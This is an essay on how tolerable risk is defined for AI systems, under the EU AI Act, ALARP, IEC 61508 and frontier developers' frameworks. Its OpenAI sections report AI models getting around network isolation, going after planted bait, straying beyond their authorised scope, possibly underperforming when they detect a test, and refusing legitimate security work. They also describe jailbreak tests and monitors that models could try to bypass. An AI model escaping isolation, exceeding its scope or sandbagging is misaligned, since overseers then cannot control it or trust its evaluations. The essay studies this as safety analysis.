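The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act defines risk as safety engineers do, as the probability of harm combined with its severity (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). It protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

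The EU AI Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes judging people's creditworthiness and ranking emergency patients. A hospital's triage tool is therefore high-risk whether or not anyone expects it to fail. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a *safety component* of a product, or is itself a product, that needs an outside body's assessment under certain EU product laws.

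The 2024 definition of a safety component covered any component that fulfils a safety function, and any whose "failure or malfunctioning … endangers the health and safety of persons or property". These correspond to two kinds of dangerous failure, one that disables protection and one that creates a hazardous situation. The Omnibus kept both parts, and the definition now specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, determines that purpose.

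EU lawmakers wanted to stop the definition of "safety component" from covering harmless software. Another new provision therefore excludes AI that companies use only for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, automation or quality control. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its purpose, so a company cannot avoid the rules by describing the robot's steering software as "automation".

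This test can still miss harm that occurs without failure. Suppose a program chooses the shortest route for each robot, and at noon that route runs through the canteen queue. The program endangers people only while it works, because the robots stop if it crashes. On a literal reading, the program would not be a safety component, although a court might decide that choosing such a route was a malfunction.

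The Act's definition of a *serious incident* is broader, because it covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An accident in which crates crushed a worker's leg would count even if the robot had worked as specified, but a camera's failure to detect 500 people would not count if it hurt none of them.

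An authority that heard only about serious incidents would therefore learn of many dangerous failures too late. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring high-risk systems to log events that help identify risky situations. But a camera cannot log a person it did not detect, so someone would have to compare its logs with another record, such as a door sensor's.

### What Article 9 leaves to the provider

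The duty to manage risk is in Article 9. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of that article, the provider has to do four things:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
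4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks identified in the first step.

The residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". The quoted sentence does not specify who makes this judgment. VDE, a German engineering association, takes this to be the provider, which may not sell the system if it judges the risk unacceptable.

Article 9 applies this test to each hazard and to the system as a whole. The overall test is needed because small risks add up. If a robot had 50 hazards and each injured one person per 100,000 robot-years, together they would injure 50 people over the same period. A company that tolerated at most 10 injuries per 100,000 robot-years might accept every hazard separately but would still have to reject the robot.

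The article sets no numerical thresholds. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Because providers must set the threshold in advance, a company can't measure 1 miss in 1,000 and then call that its target. It could still choose a target that lenient at the start, and an inspector would have no figure in the article to cite against it.

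Another paragraph limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. This is more sensibly read as a limit on what providers have to fix, with the risks they cannot fix still counted in the overall residual risk. Read literally, it would mean that a provider could leave a severe risk out of the assessment because nothing reasonable could be done about it.

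Lawyers have also debated how much risk reduction is enough. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* preferred amendments from the European Parliament that would have tied acceptability to what is reasonable. The final article leaves "acceptable" unqualified and requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", without mentioning cost. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using established legal principles, including proportionality, to interpret which residual risks are acceptable. This would prevent absurd results, such as requiring a warehouse camera that costs more than the warehouse. Courts have not yet had reason to decide the question because these duties do not apply yet.

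The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under product law. A provider that sells a triage tool before the date that applies to it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A provider that retrains the tool will have to decide whether that is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

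Article 9 does not apply directly to the warehouse robot, because the European Union has moved machinery to a different part of the Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The robot's maker will probably face a similar test of residual risk, but the Commission has not yet written it. Developers of general-purpose models come under separate rules, supported by a voluntary code of practice.

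The frameworks compare as follows:

| Framework | Where failure enters | Where risk enters | Who decides what is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | As one possible source of risk | As the effect of uncertainty on objectives | The organisation |
| NIST framework | Through reliability, which is separate from safety | As the probability of an event and the size of its consequences | The organisation, within law and industry norms |
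| EU AI Act | In deciding whether a part of a product is a safety component | As the probability and severity of harm, including harm to rights | The provider, under the supervision of authorities |
| IEC 61508 | As the rate or probability of dangerous failure of a safety function | In working out how much protection that function must give | Whoever applies the standard, guided by regulators and society's values |

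### Rules for choosing a level

Engineers and regulators commonly use one of three rules, or a mixture of them, to decide how much risk is tolerable. Under the rule *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), an operator must keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. British nuclear regulators rely on this rule. According to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan), operators submit safety cases that list the hazards and justify not reducing the risk further, and the regulator judges each case individually.

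Suppose the company with 1,000 robots and 20 injuries a year can buy a camera that halves the misses. The camera costs £500 per robot and lasts five years, so equipping the fleet costs £100,000 a year. This prevents 10 injuries a year, at a cost of £10,000 per injury prevented. If the company values preventing an injury at £30,000, it has to buy the camera.

A better camera would halve the misses again, for another £5,000 per robot. That is £1 million a year to prevent 5 injuries, or £200,000 per injury prevented. The company could argue that this is grossly disproportionate and stop at 10 injuries a year. If the price later fell to £500 per robot, preventing each injury would cost £20,000, and the company would have to buy the camera. The tolerable level of risk under ALARP therefore falls as technology gets cheaper. The rule's weakness is that it relies on cost estimates from the company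 that would have to pay.

ALARP also needs an upper limit, or a company could justify a very dangerous machine by showing that improvements were expensive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It would normally regard any higher risk as intolerable, whatever the benefits.

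Another rule is that a new system must be *no worse than the existing one*. If 2,000 robots replace forklift trucks that injured 50 people a year, each robot may injure up to 50 ÷ 2,000 = 0.025 people a year. The rule is easy to defend because people have already lived with that level of risk, but if the existing system is dangerous, the new one may be just as dangerous. In medicine, developers often compare an AI system with doctors' past performance, but Habli cautions that this record may be a poor guide to new or unforeseen situations.

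Makers of self-driving cars have to show that their systems prevent accidents at least as well as the drivers they replace. In 2021 Britain's transport secretary promoted self-driving cars by pointing out that 85 per cent of road accidents involve human error. Fowler calls this argument a serious non sequitur, because it counts the accidents that drivers cause but not those they prevent. Britain had 1,752 reported road deaths in the year to June 2019. If human drivers also avoided 10 million situations that could have killed someone, an automated system that made no human errors but mishandled 1 in 1,000 of those situations would kill 10,000 people.

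A regulator can instead set a *fixed numerical limit*. Behrens and Özcan report that US nuclear operators must show that the risk of damage to a reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. The French limit for reactor failure appears to be ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000, although their text misprints it as "105". A fixed limit is clear and applies equally to everyone, but it gives a company no reason to improve once it has met the limit. Its value also depends on the quality of the evidence that the company has met it. Finally, it allows total harm to grow with the number of machines. A country with 100 reactors that only just met the US limit should expect core damage about once a century, and one with 400 reactors about once every 25 years.

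For the robot, the three rules give very different answers. The fixed limit here is an invented one, of 1 injury per 10,000 robot-years.

| Rule | Highest tolerable number of injuries per robot per year | Do the original camera's 0.02 injuries from misses pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the forklifts | 0.025 | Yes |
| ALARP, at the prices above | 0.01 | No |
| Fixed limit | 0.0001 | No |

A supplier who can choose the rule can decide whether its robots pass. When late stops and toppling crates are counted, each robot causes about 0.068 injuries a year and fails all three rules.

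Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in the nuclear, food, medicine and aviation industries, and companies have to prove that they meet it. They also found that AI developers mostly governed themselves, under voluntary commitments. The AI Act will make risk management compulsory for high-risk systems in the EU, but Article 9 still lets the provider set the acceptable level. A practical reason is that no agency could set one figure for both triage tools and loan software. An agency could still publish figures for common products, or at least require companies to publish theirs.

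### Is "absence of unreasonable risk" too weak for driverless cars?

The car industry's standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in a certain context. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the lawyer William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that this test is too weak for automated vehicles.

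Koopman and Widen argue that existing standards concentrate on reducing risk from hazards that engineers have identified, and assume that a person supervises the vehicle. A driverless car will encounter hazards that nobody identified. It has to recognise for itself when it has left its operating conditions, and respect legal and ethical limits that a human driver would otherwise be responsible for. Koopman and Widen would treat safety as a set of constraints that the vehicle must satisfy, with a limit on risk as only one kind.

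Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 80 of people in cars and 20 of pedestrians. Driverless cars reduce the deaths in cars to 30 but increase pedestrian deaths to 30. The total falls from 100 to 60, so an assessor who looks only at the total will call the risk reasonable. The cars would still fail a constraint that pedestrians must be no worse off. If they ran red lights, they would also fail a constraint against doing so, however few people that killed.

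Defenders of the test can reply that it already permits this conclusion. The definition doesn't require an assessor to use the total, and a society may well object morally to protecting passengers at the expense of pedestrians. The test also covers malfunctions, poor performance and bad specifications, so a company can organise all its evidence around one claim. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has built its published safety case around that claim.

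Constraints also have difficulties, because someone has to choose them and they can conflict. In the example, a strict rule that no group may be worse off would keep the cars off the road, and 40 more people would die each year than if the cars were allowed. A city might reasonably require changes that protect pedestrians instead of banning the cars.

Koopman is right that a company can claim an absence of unreasonable risk without examining who is harmed or whether its cars obey the law. His objection is stronger against this lax use of the test than against the definition itself. A company can keep the test and answer most of the objection by writing down specific constraints, including one for pedestrians, and showing that its cars satisfy each one.

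### Who bears the risk

Habli asks, "Acceptable risk to whom and given what else". He regards acceptability as a social rather than a technical question, so the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should take part in the decision. They need to know the benefits, the physical, psychological and social risks, and who receives each.

For example, the company gets the faster deliveries, while the warehouse cleaners suffer half of all the injuries from missed people. The cleaners make only 2 of the 200 entries per robot each year, but the original camera misses them so often that they suffer 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01 injuries per robot each year.

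"Given what else" covers the alternatives and the other things people would have to give up. The cleaners might prefer brighter overalls to a new camera, or point out that they could clean while the robots are charging. Such suggestions can reduce risk more cheaply than an engineer's proposals. Habli also counts limits on autonomy among the things people give up, so a rule that cleaners may never enter without permission would have a drawback to weigh even if it prevented every injury.

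Consultation has limits too. The cleaners may accept a dangerous arrangement because they fear losing their jobs, and if all the workers vote, the others could outvote them. Consultation may also not produce a number an engineer can design for. A company would do better to combine it with a maximum risk for any one group, which a majority could not waive. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but it does not require them to ask those people what they would accept.

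### Working backwards for the robot

Once somebody has chosen a tolerable level, an engineer can calculate how often the camera may miss a person. Suppose the company, after consulting its workers, accepts 1 injury per 10,000 robot-years. With 1,000 robots, that is one injury every ten years. The calculation is the one that gave the original risk, solved for the miss rate:

0.0001 injuries = 200 entries × miss rate × 0.1 injuries per miss

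miss rate = 0.0001 ÷ (200 × 0.1) = 0.000005

The camera may miss at most 5 people in a million. The original camera misses 1,000 in a million, so its miss rate would have to fall by a factor of 200.

This target gives the entire allowance to people the camera misses. Toppling crates alone cause about 0.04 injuries per robot a year, which is 400 times the tolerable level, so the robot would be far too dangerous even if the camera never missed anyone. Fowler recommends first working out how much risk would remain if every safety function worked perfectly, and setting targets for failure only if that risk is below the tolerable level. The company therefore has to fix the crates first and then divide the allowance among the remaining hazards. If a third of it went to people the camera misses, the target would fall to about 1.7 in a million.

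Expressing the target of 5 in a million as a safety integrity level (SIL) needs care, because IEC 61508 has two tables of SILs, which Fowler combines. One limits dangerous failures per hour, and the other limits the probability of a dangerous failure each time the function is needed. Each SIL band includes its lower figure but not its upper one.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of dangerous failure per demand |
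|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

In this notation, 10⁻⁷ is 1 in 10 million. The per-demand column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as closing an emergency shutdown valve. The hourly column is for functions that act more often or continuously. The two columns roughly agree for a function that acts once a year, because a probability of 10⁻³ per demand, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, is about 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

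People enter the robot's area 200 times a year, so the hourly column applies. At 5 misses in a million, each robot has 200 × 0.000005 = 0.001 dangerous misses a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band, close to SIL 3. The original camera, with 0.2 misses a year, has about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour and does not reach SIL 1.

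If someone used the wrong column, the same camera would appear to exceed SIL 4, the highest level in the standard, because a probability of 5 in a million per demand is below the SIL 4 band.

The hourly target is practical because it does not depend on how often people enter. If entries rose to 2,000 a year, the company could still tolerate only 0.001 dangerous misses per robot a year, so the hourly target would stay the same. But the target per entry would become ten times stricter, at 5 in 10 million. A supplier who guarantees a miss rate per entry therefore needs to know how often people enter.

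Even so, the comparison with SIL 2 is only an analogy, because a SIL applies to a complete safety function, which here runs from the camera through the software to the brakes. The IEC notes that a SIL is not a property of a system or a component, so "a SIL 2 camera" is at best shorthand for a camera suitable for use in a SIL 2 function. If the brakes also failed dangerously once in 10 million hours, the whole function would have about 2.1 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, nearly twice what the company had decided to tolerate.

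Meeting the numerical target is only part of what a SIL requires. The standard also sets rules for how engineers design, manufacture, operate and maintain the equipment, and these rules are stricter at higher levels. They are meant to control systematic failures, which a failure rate describes poorly. Most of a trained detector's misses are systematic failures. The supplier can say that the target is within the SIL 2 band, but to claim SIL 2 it would need evidence about the whole safety function and how engineers developed it.

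## Judging general-purpose models, which have no single function to fail

The warehouse company could set a target of 5 misses in a million because it knew what the camera had to do, where it worked and how often people walked in. The developer of a general-purpose model knows none of this. In one morning, the same model may translate a lease, answer a parent's question about paracetamol and look for flaws in a web server. No single requirement covers all of these tasks, so nobody can list the outputs that would count as failures.

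Counting demands is just as difficult. Suppose a model receives 1 billion requests in a month, of which 10,000 ask for help with breaking into a computer system, and the model helps with 1,000 of those. If every request counts as a demand, the failure rate is 1 in a million. If only the requests for help with break-ins count, it is 1 in 10. But suppose half of those 10,000 requests came from security staff testing their employers' systems and half from attackers, and the security staff received 900 of the 1,000 answers. Then the model helped attackers with 100 of their 5,000 requests, a rate of 1 in 50, and wrongly refused 4,100 requests from security staff. The developer usually can't calculate the rate for attackers because it doesn't know who is asking.

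### Operating conditions for each use

Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that evaluating the safety of general-purpose models is intractable unless someone defines the conditions in which they will operate. She proposes extending the operational design domain, which defines those conditions for automated driving, to AI in general. A car safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets, and a model safe for drafting letters may be unsafe for ranking patients. Each intended use therefore needs its own risk assessment. Aviation regulators work this way, certifying a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

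Khlaaf's template for describing operating conditions has five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. The analyst has to consider every heading, including those that don't seem risky. A hospital that built its triage tool on a general-purpose model would list the people involved as the nurse who enters the measurements, the patient, and the doctor who can override the tool's ranking. Under protected characteristics, it would consider language and might ask whether the tool ranks patients too low when a relative translates their symptoms. The hospital also knows roughly how many patients arrive each night, so it can count demands and use the same methods as the warehouse.

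One objection is that developers release one model for all uses, so they would have to examine every area of application, including uses their customers have not yet invented, whereas the hospital has to examine only one area. Khlaaf lists 17 areas and 8 main kinds of people, which make 136 combinations before the other three headings are counted. Khlaaf replies that nobody should assume developers have to do all this first, because established safety practice has never evaluated a technology for every conceivable task.

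Setting operating conditions is a good answer for the hospital, but it doesn't deal with people who use a model for purposes no developer intended. Operating conditions limit risk only where somebody can enforce them, and someone planning to attack a water company will ignore them. A driverless car can use its location to stay on the roads it was designed for, but a model often has only the text of a request to indicate how it is being used. Developers also can't control how people use a model once they have published it for anyone to download.

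### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable models, known as *frontier* models, mostly start by assessing what a model can do. In their policies, a *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) identified four parts that these policies usually have. The developer identifies ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, tests for the abilities this would require, specifies safeguards for each level of ability, and sets up oversight to make sure staff follow the policy.

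If a model cannot help anyone design a biological weapon, even a complete failure of the filter meant to block such requests would do little harm, so nobody has to count the filter's failures. Once the model can help, that argument no longer works, and safety depends on the filter and other protections.

A model crosses a threshold by becoming better at something, often as its developer intended, so crossing one is not a failure. In safety terms, the new ability is a hazard, like the moving robot, and the threshold marks the point where that hazard becomes serious enough to need a specified protection.

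Thresholds cover only the catastrophes that a developer has chosen to track. A threshold for cyberattacks does not protect the parent who gets the wrong dose from the pharmacy's chatbot, so the pharmacy still has to assess the chatbot as Khlaaf recommends, even if the model's developer has followed its own policy perfectly.

### OpenAI's framework, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of these policies. It tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and defines two levels of ability, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model at the High level must have safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs stronger safeguards during development. OpenAI applied this process to cybersecurity when it assessed its model GPT-6 Astra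 in 2026.

OpenAI considers two ways a model could cause severe harm through cyberattacks. A criminal or hostile government could use it to attack a well-protected system, or the model could carry out an attack that nobody authorised.

A *zero-day exploit* is a working attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can develop zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

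On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had concluded that the model did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that could take control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

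OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools or instructions may reveal more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public account of how the company meets legal requirements, says that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, it may treat the model as if it has. This is a sensible default, since unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones. It works less well if a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability.

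To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added programs that detect them. It also looks for abuse afterwards. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI trained the model to respect restrictions and added monitors that can stop its work.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It decided that Astra's did, but at first it let only a small group of testers use the model for the most advanced cybersecurity work.

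### Where failure comes back

Although a general-purpose model has no single function to fail, the safeguards its developer relies on do have functions that can fail. Astra's safeguards against misuse have to prevent attackers from getting help with exploits, so letting such a request through is a dangerous failure. Blocking an engineer who is trying to repair a hospital's software looks like a safe failure, but the hospital stays exposed until the engineer finds another way to fix it. OpenAI expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

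Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model fell to about a fifth of what it was, but an attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, would still have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The case for release therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards, and OpenAI left the detailed results on those safeguards for a later document.

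The other function is to stay within the scope people have authorised. In Fowler's terms, a filter missing a request is a loss of protection, while a model breaking into a system nobody asked it to touch is corrupt operation, which creates a new danger.

OpenAI measured this second kind of failure by testing how models respond when an automatic reviewer rejects a command. The model can stop, look for a safer way, retry a similar command or exploit a weakness to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI counts the last two as failures. Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer. The test resembles the engineer's method of starting from a function and sorting the possible outputs, although it covers only one situation.

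In another test, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and placed bait in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The tests were simulations without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have, so the 56 per cent figure doesn't show how often Sol would do this in ordinary use.

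### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

Several decisions that year followed from an assessment or an incident:

| Date | What OpenAI had found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| By 18 August | Growing risks inside its own research, after the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold |
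| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Approved release, with restricted access to advanced cyber abilities |
| 20 September | A model in training had got around network isolation | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved its planned October release |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber was Critical | Released it to a small group of vetted customers |

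The length of the September halt comes from a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) on OpenAI's November safety statement. The account of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a September 2026 Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The thresholds influenced OpenAI, since it delayed valuable work before anyone had shown that Astra was dangerous in practice. A Critical rating led OpenAI to require more safeguards and then judge for itself whether they were good enough, but it did not prevent release.

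The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the reported problem was the model's behaviour. A developer can add safeguards around a model that is very good at finding flaws, but releasing one that ignores the limits of its task is harder to justify because it may ignore the safeguards too. Astra itself had done well in OpenAI's tests of such behaviour. The tests of the two models may have differed, but a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

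Many of the problems in the table occurred during training or testing, before any customer had access. OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its existing Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way. A model can do harm in the laboratory, just as a warehouse robot can cause an accident while engineers are testing it, and a policy that concentrates on release will miss that harm.

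OpenAI has also begun to define operating conditions for its most dangerous abilities. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, GPT-6 Cyber is for approved customers who do authorised security work, such as testing a company's defences. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, has begun to release fixes. Khlaaf's approach fits this product much better than it fits a chatbot open to everyone, because the users are known and the purpose is stated. An assessor can therefore ask how often a customer might misuse the model, how much harm an error would do, and how many flaws defenders would repair in the meantime.

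In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They could find out whether a safeguard works as OpenAI claims, but they would need a stated level of tolerable risk to judge whether it works well enough.

### How much risk do the frameworks accept?

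The frameworks state this level in words:

| Document | Harm in question | Level accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | "Acceptable levels", with safety margins |
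| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025 version | For one category, harm from models that pursue misaligned goals | "Acceptable levels" |

The wording from Anthropic comes from *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of developers' policies. None of the three passages includes a probability.

The second document also shows how a developer applies the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI uses it as the public summary of the safety and security framework it maintains under the code, and to comply with a Californian law. On publishing it in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In the newer document, OpenAI commits to weigh the scale and probability of harm, to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and to record foreseeable conditions under which that justification might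 no longer hold. These duties are useful because they give an inspector something specific to check. But OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, much as Article 9 of the AI Act leaves the provider of a high-risk system to set its own threshold.

A severity limit that doesn't specify a probability permits very different levels of risk. One company could accept a 1 in 100 chance each year of an incident that kills 50 people, and another only 1 in a million. Both could call their risk "acceptable", although the first is 10,000 times as high. If ten companies each accepted a 1 in 100 chance, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 10 per cent a year.

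Developers and researchers also disagree on how severe a harm has to be. Alaga and colleagues count a risk as catastrophic from 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, and admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. An attack on hospitals that killed 200 people would fall far below it, but well above the threshold of 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance document.

Even a developer that finds its safeguards inadequate may not stop. Every policy reviewed in an early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards could not manage the risks. Anthropic changed its conditions in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, its new policy no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

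A serious argument for this change is that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and then none of them stops. The change also makes the tolerable risk depend on how far ahead a company is, which doesn't affect how much its model could harm the people exposed to it.

### Would a number help?

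Behrens and Özcan criticise AI developers for relying on a loosely defined condition that may lead to a loosely defined response. They prefer thresholds like those in nuclear power. Alaga and colleagues also suggest developers could set limits that combine the likelihood of harm with its severity.

Khlaaf doubts that anyone can yet do this properly, because machine-learning models fail in new ways that nobody can quantify the way engineers quantify hardware failures. In her view, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so even a carefully designed model may behave in ways its developers did not expect.

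A rough calculation shows how large the difficulty is. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model helps someone kill 50 people. The developer estimates that between 10 and 1,000 serious attackers a year will try to use the model, and that an attacker who gets full help will succeed between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 time in 10. The highest tolerable chance that the safeguards fail against any one attacker is then:

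lenient estimate: 0.0001 ÷ (10 × 0.001) = 0.01, or 1 in 100

strict estimate: 0.0001 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

A developer that preferred the lenient estimate could accept safeguards that fail 10,000 times as often, so setting a numerical limit still requires judgement. But outsiders can see where that judgement lies, and can then dispute the number of attackers or fund research that narrows the range. They can't do this when the standard is only the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, makes a similar complaint that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse.

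Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that if extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible probability of it makes the risk infinite, so no model could pass. They suggest that the ALARP rule eases this problem, but I don't think it does. If the loss is infinite, no finite cost of reducing its probability is ever grossly disproportionate, so the developer would have to keep reducing it forever. ALARP helps only after somebody has given the loss a finite value or set a probability below which they will ignore it.

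Numerical limits are more practical for individual safeguards. Before testing a filter, a developer can publish the highest acceptable miss rate, then measure how often the filter misses attacks from a fixed set and let an outside assessor repeat the test. Publishing the limit first would stop the developer from choosing it after seeing the result, though passing the test would not establish that the overall risk is tolerable.

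### Should frontier safety cases follow established practice?

Some researchers want developers to support their release decisions with safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning it does not pose unacceptable risk. The idea has since spread to developers' own policies and to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

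Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from established safety engineering, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method. The argument for using safety cases in AI is that they have worked in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. That success is no reason to expect the same results if AI developers leave out what engineers in those industries do.

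Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. They want developers to start a safety case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model. Many proposed safety cases instead begin when a model is finished. The developer tests it for dangerous abilities, finds no problem and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe.

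One proposal outlines how a developer would manage the risk that a model helps with chemical or biological weapons. The hazard arises partly because the training data include relevant information and are too extensive for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on people's preferences so that it learns to refuse. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds another kind of training to deal with some of the requests that still get through. At each step, the developer records the remaining risk and who accepted it. The developer must also record new problems that the protections cause, such as a greater tendency to flatter users after preference training.

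They also criticise definitions that recognise only catastrophes. A model that has learned the wrong goal may flatter a user today, and a later version may damage a power grid. If a definition counts the goal as a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, a developer can ignore earlier, less harmful signs of the same defect. This objection applies to most capability thresholds, since they are tied to severe harm.

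Less convincingly, they suggest that developers' levels of dangerous capability could play a role like that of safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL limits how often a protection may fail, whereas a capability level mostly describes how dangerous the model could be without protection. That makes it closer to the risk assessment that comes before a SIL. To work like a SIL, it would need a rule such as "at this level, the safeguards may fail against at most 1 attacker in 10,000".

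Other critics doubt that safety cases are worth having. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks they have bad effects on how people reason, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout a system's life and that testing continues after release. This answers the objection for safety cases that are done properly, but is less reassuring about companies under pressure to release a model. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision already made.

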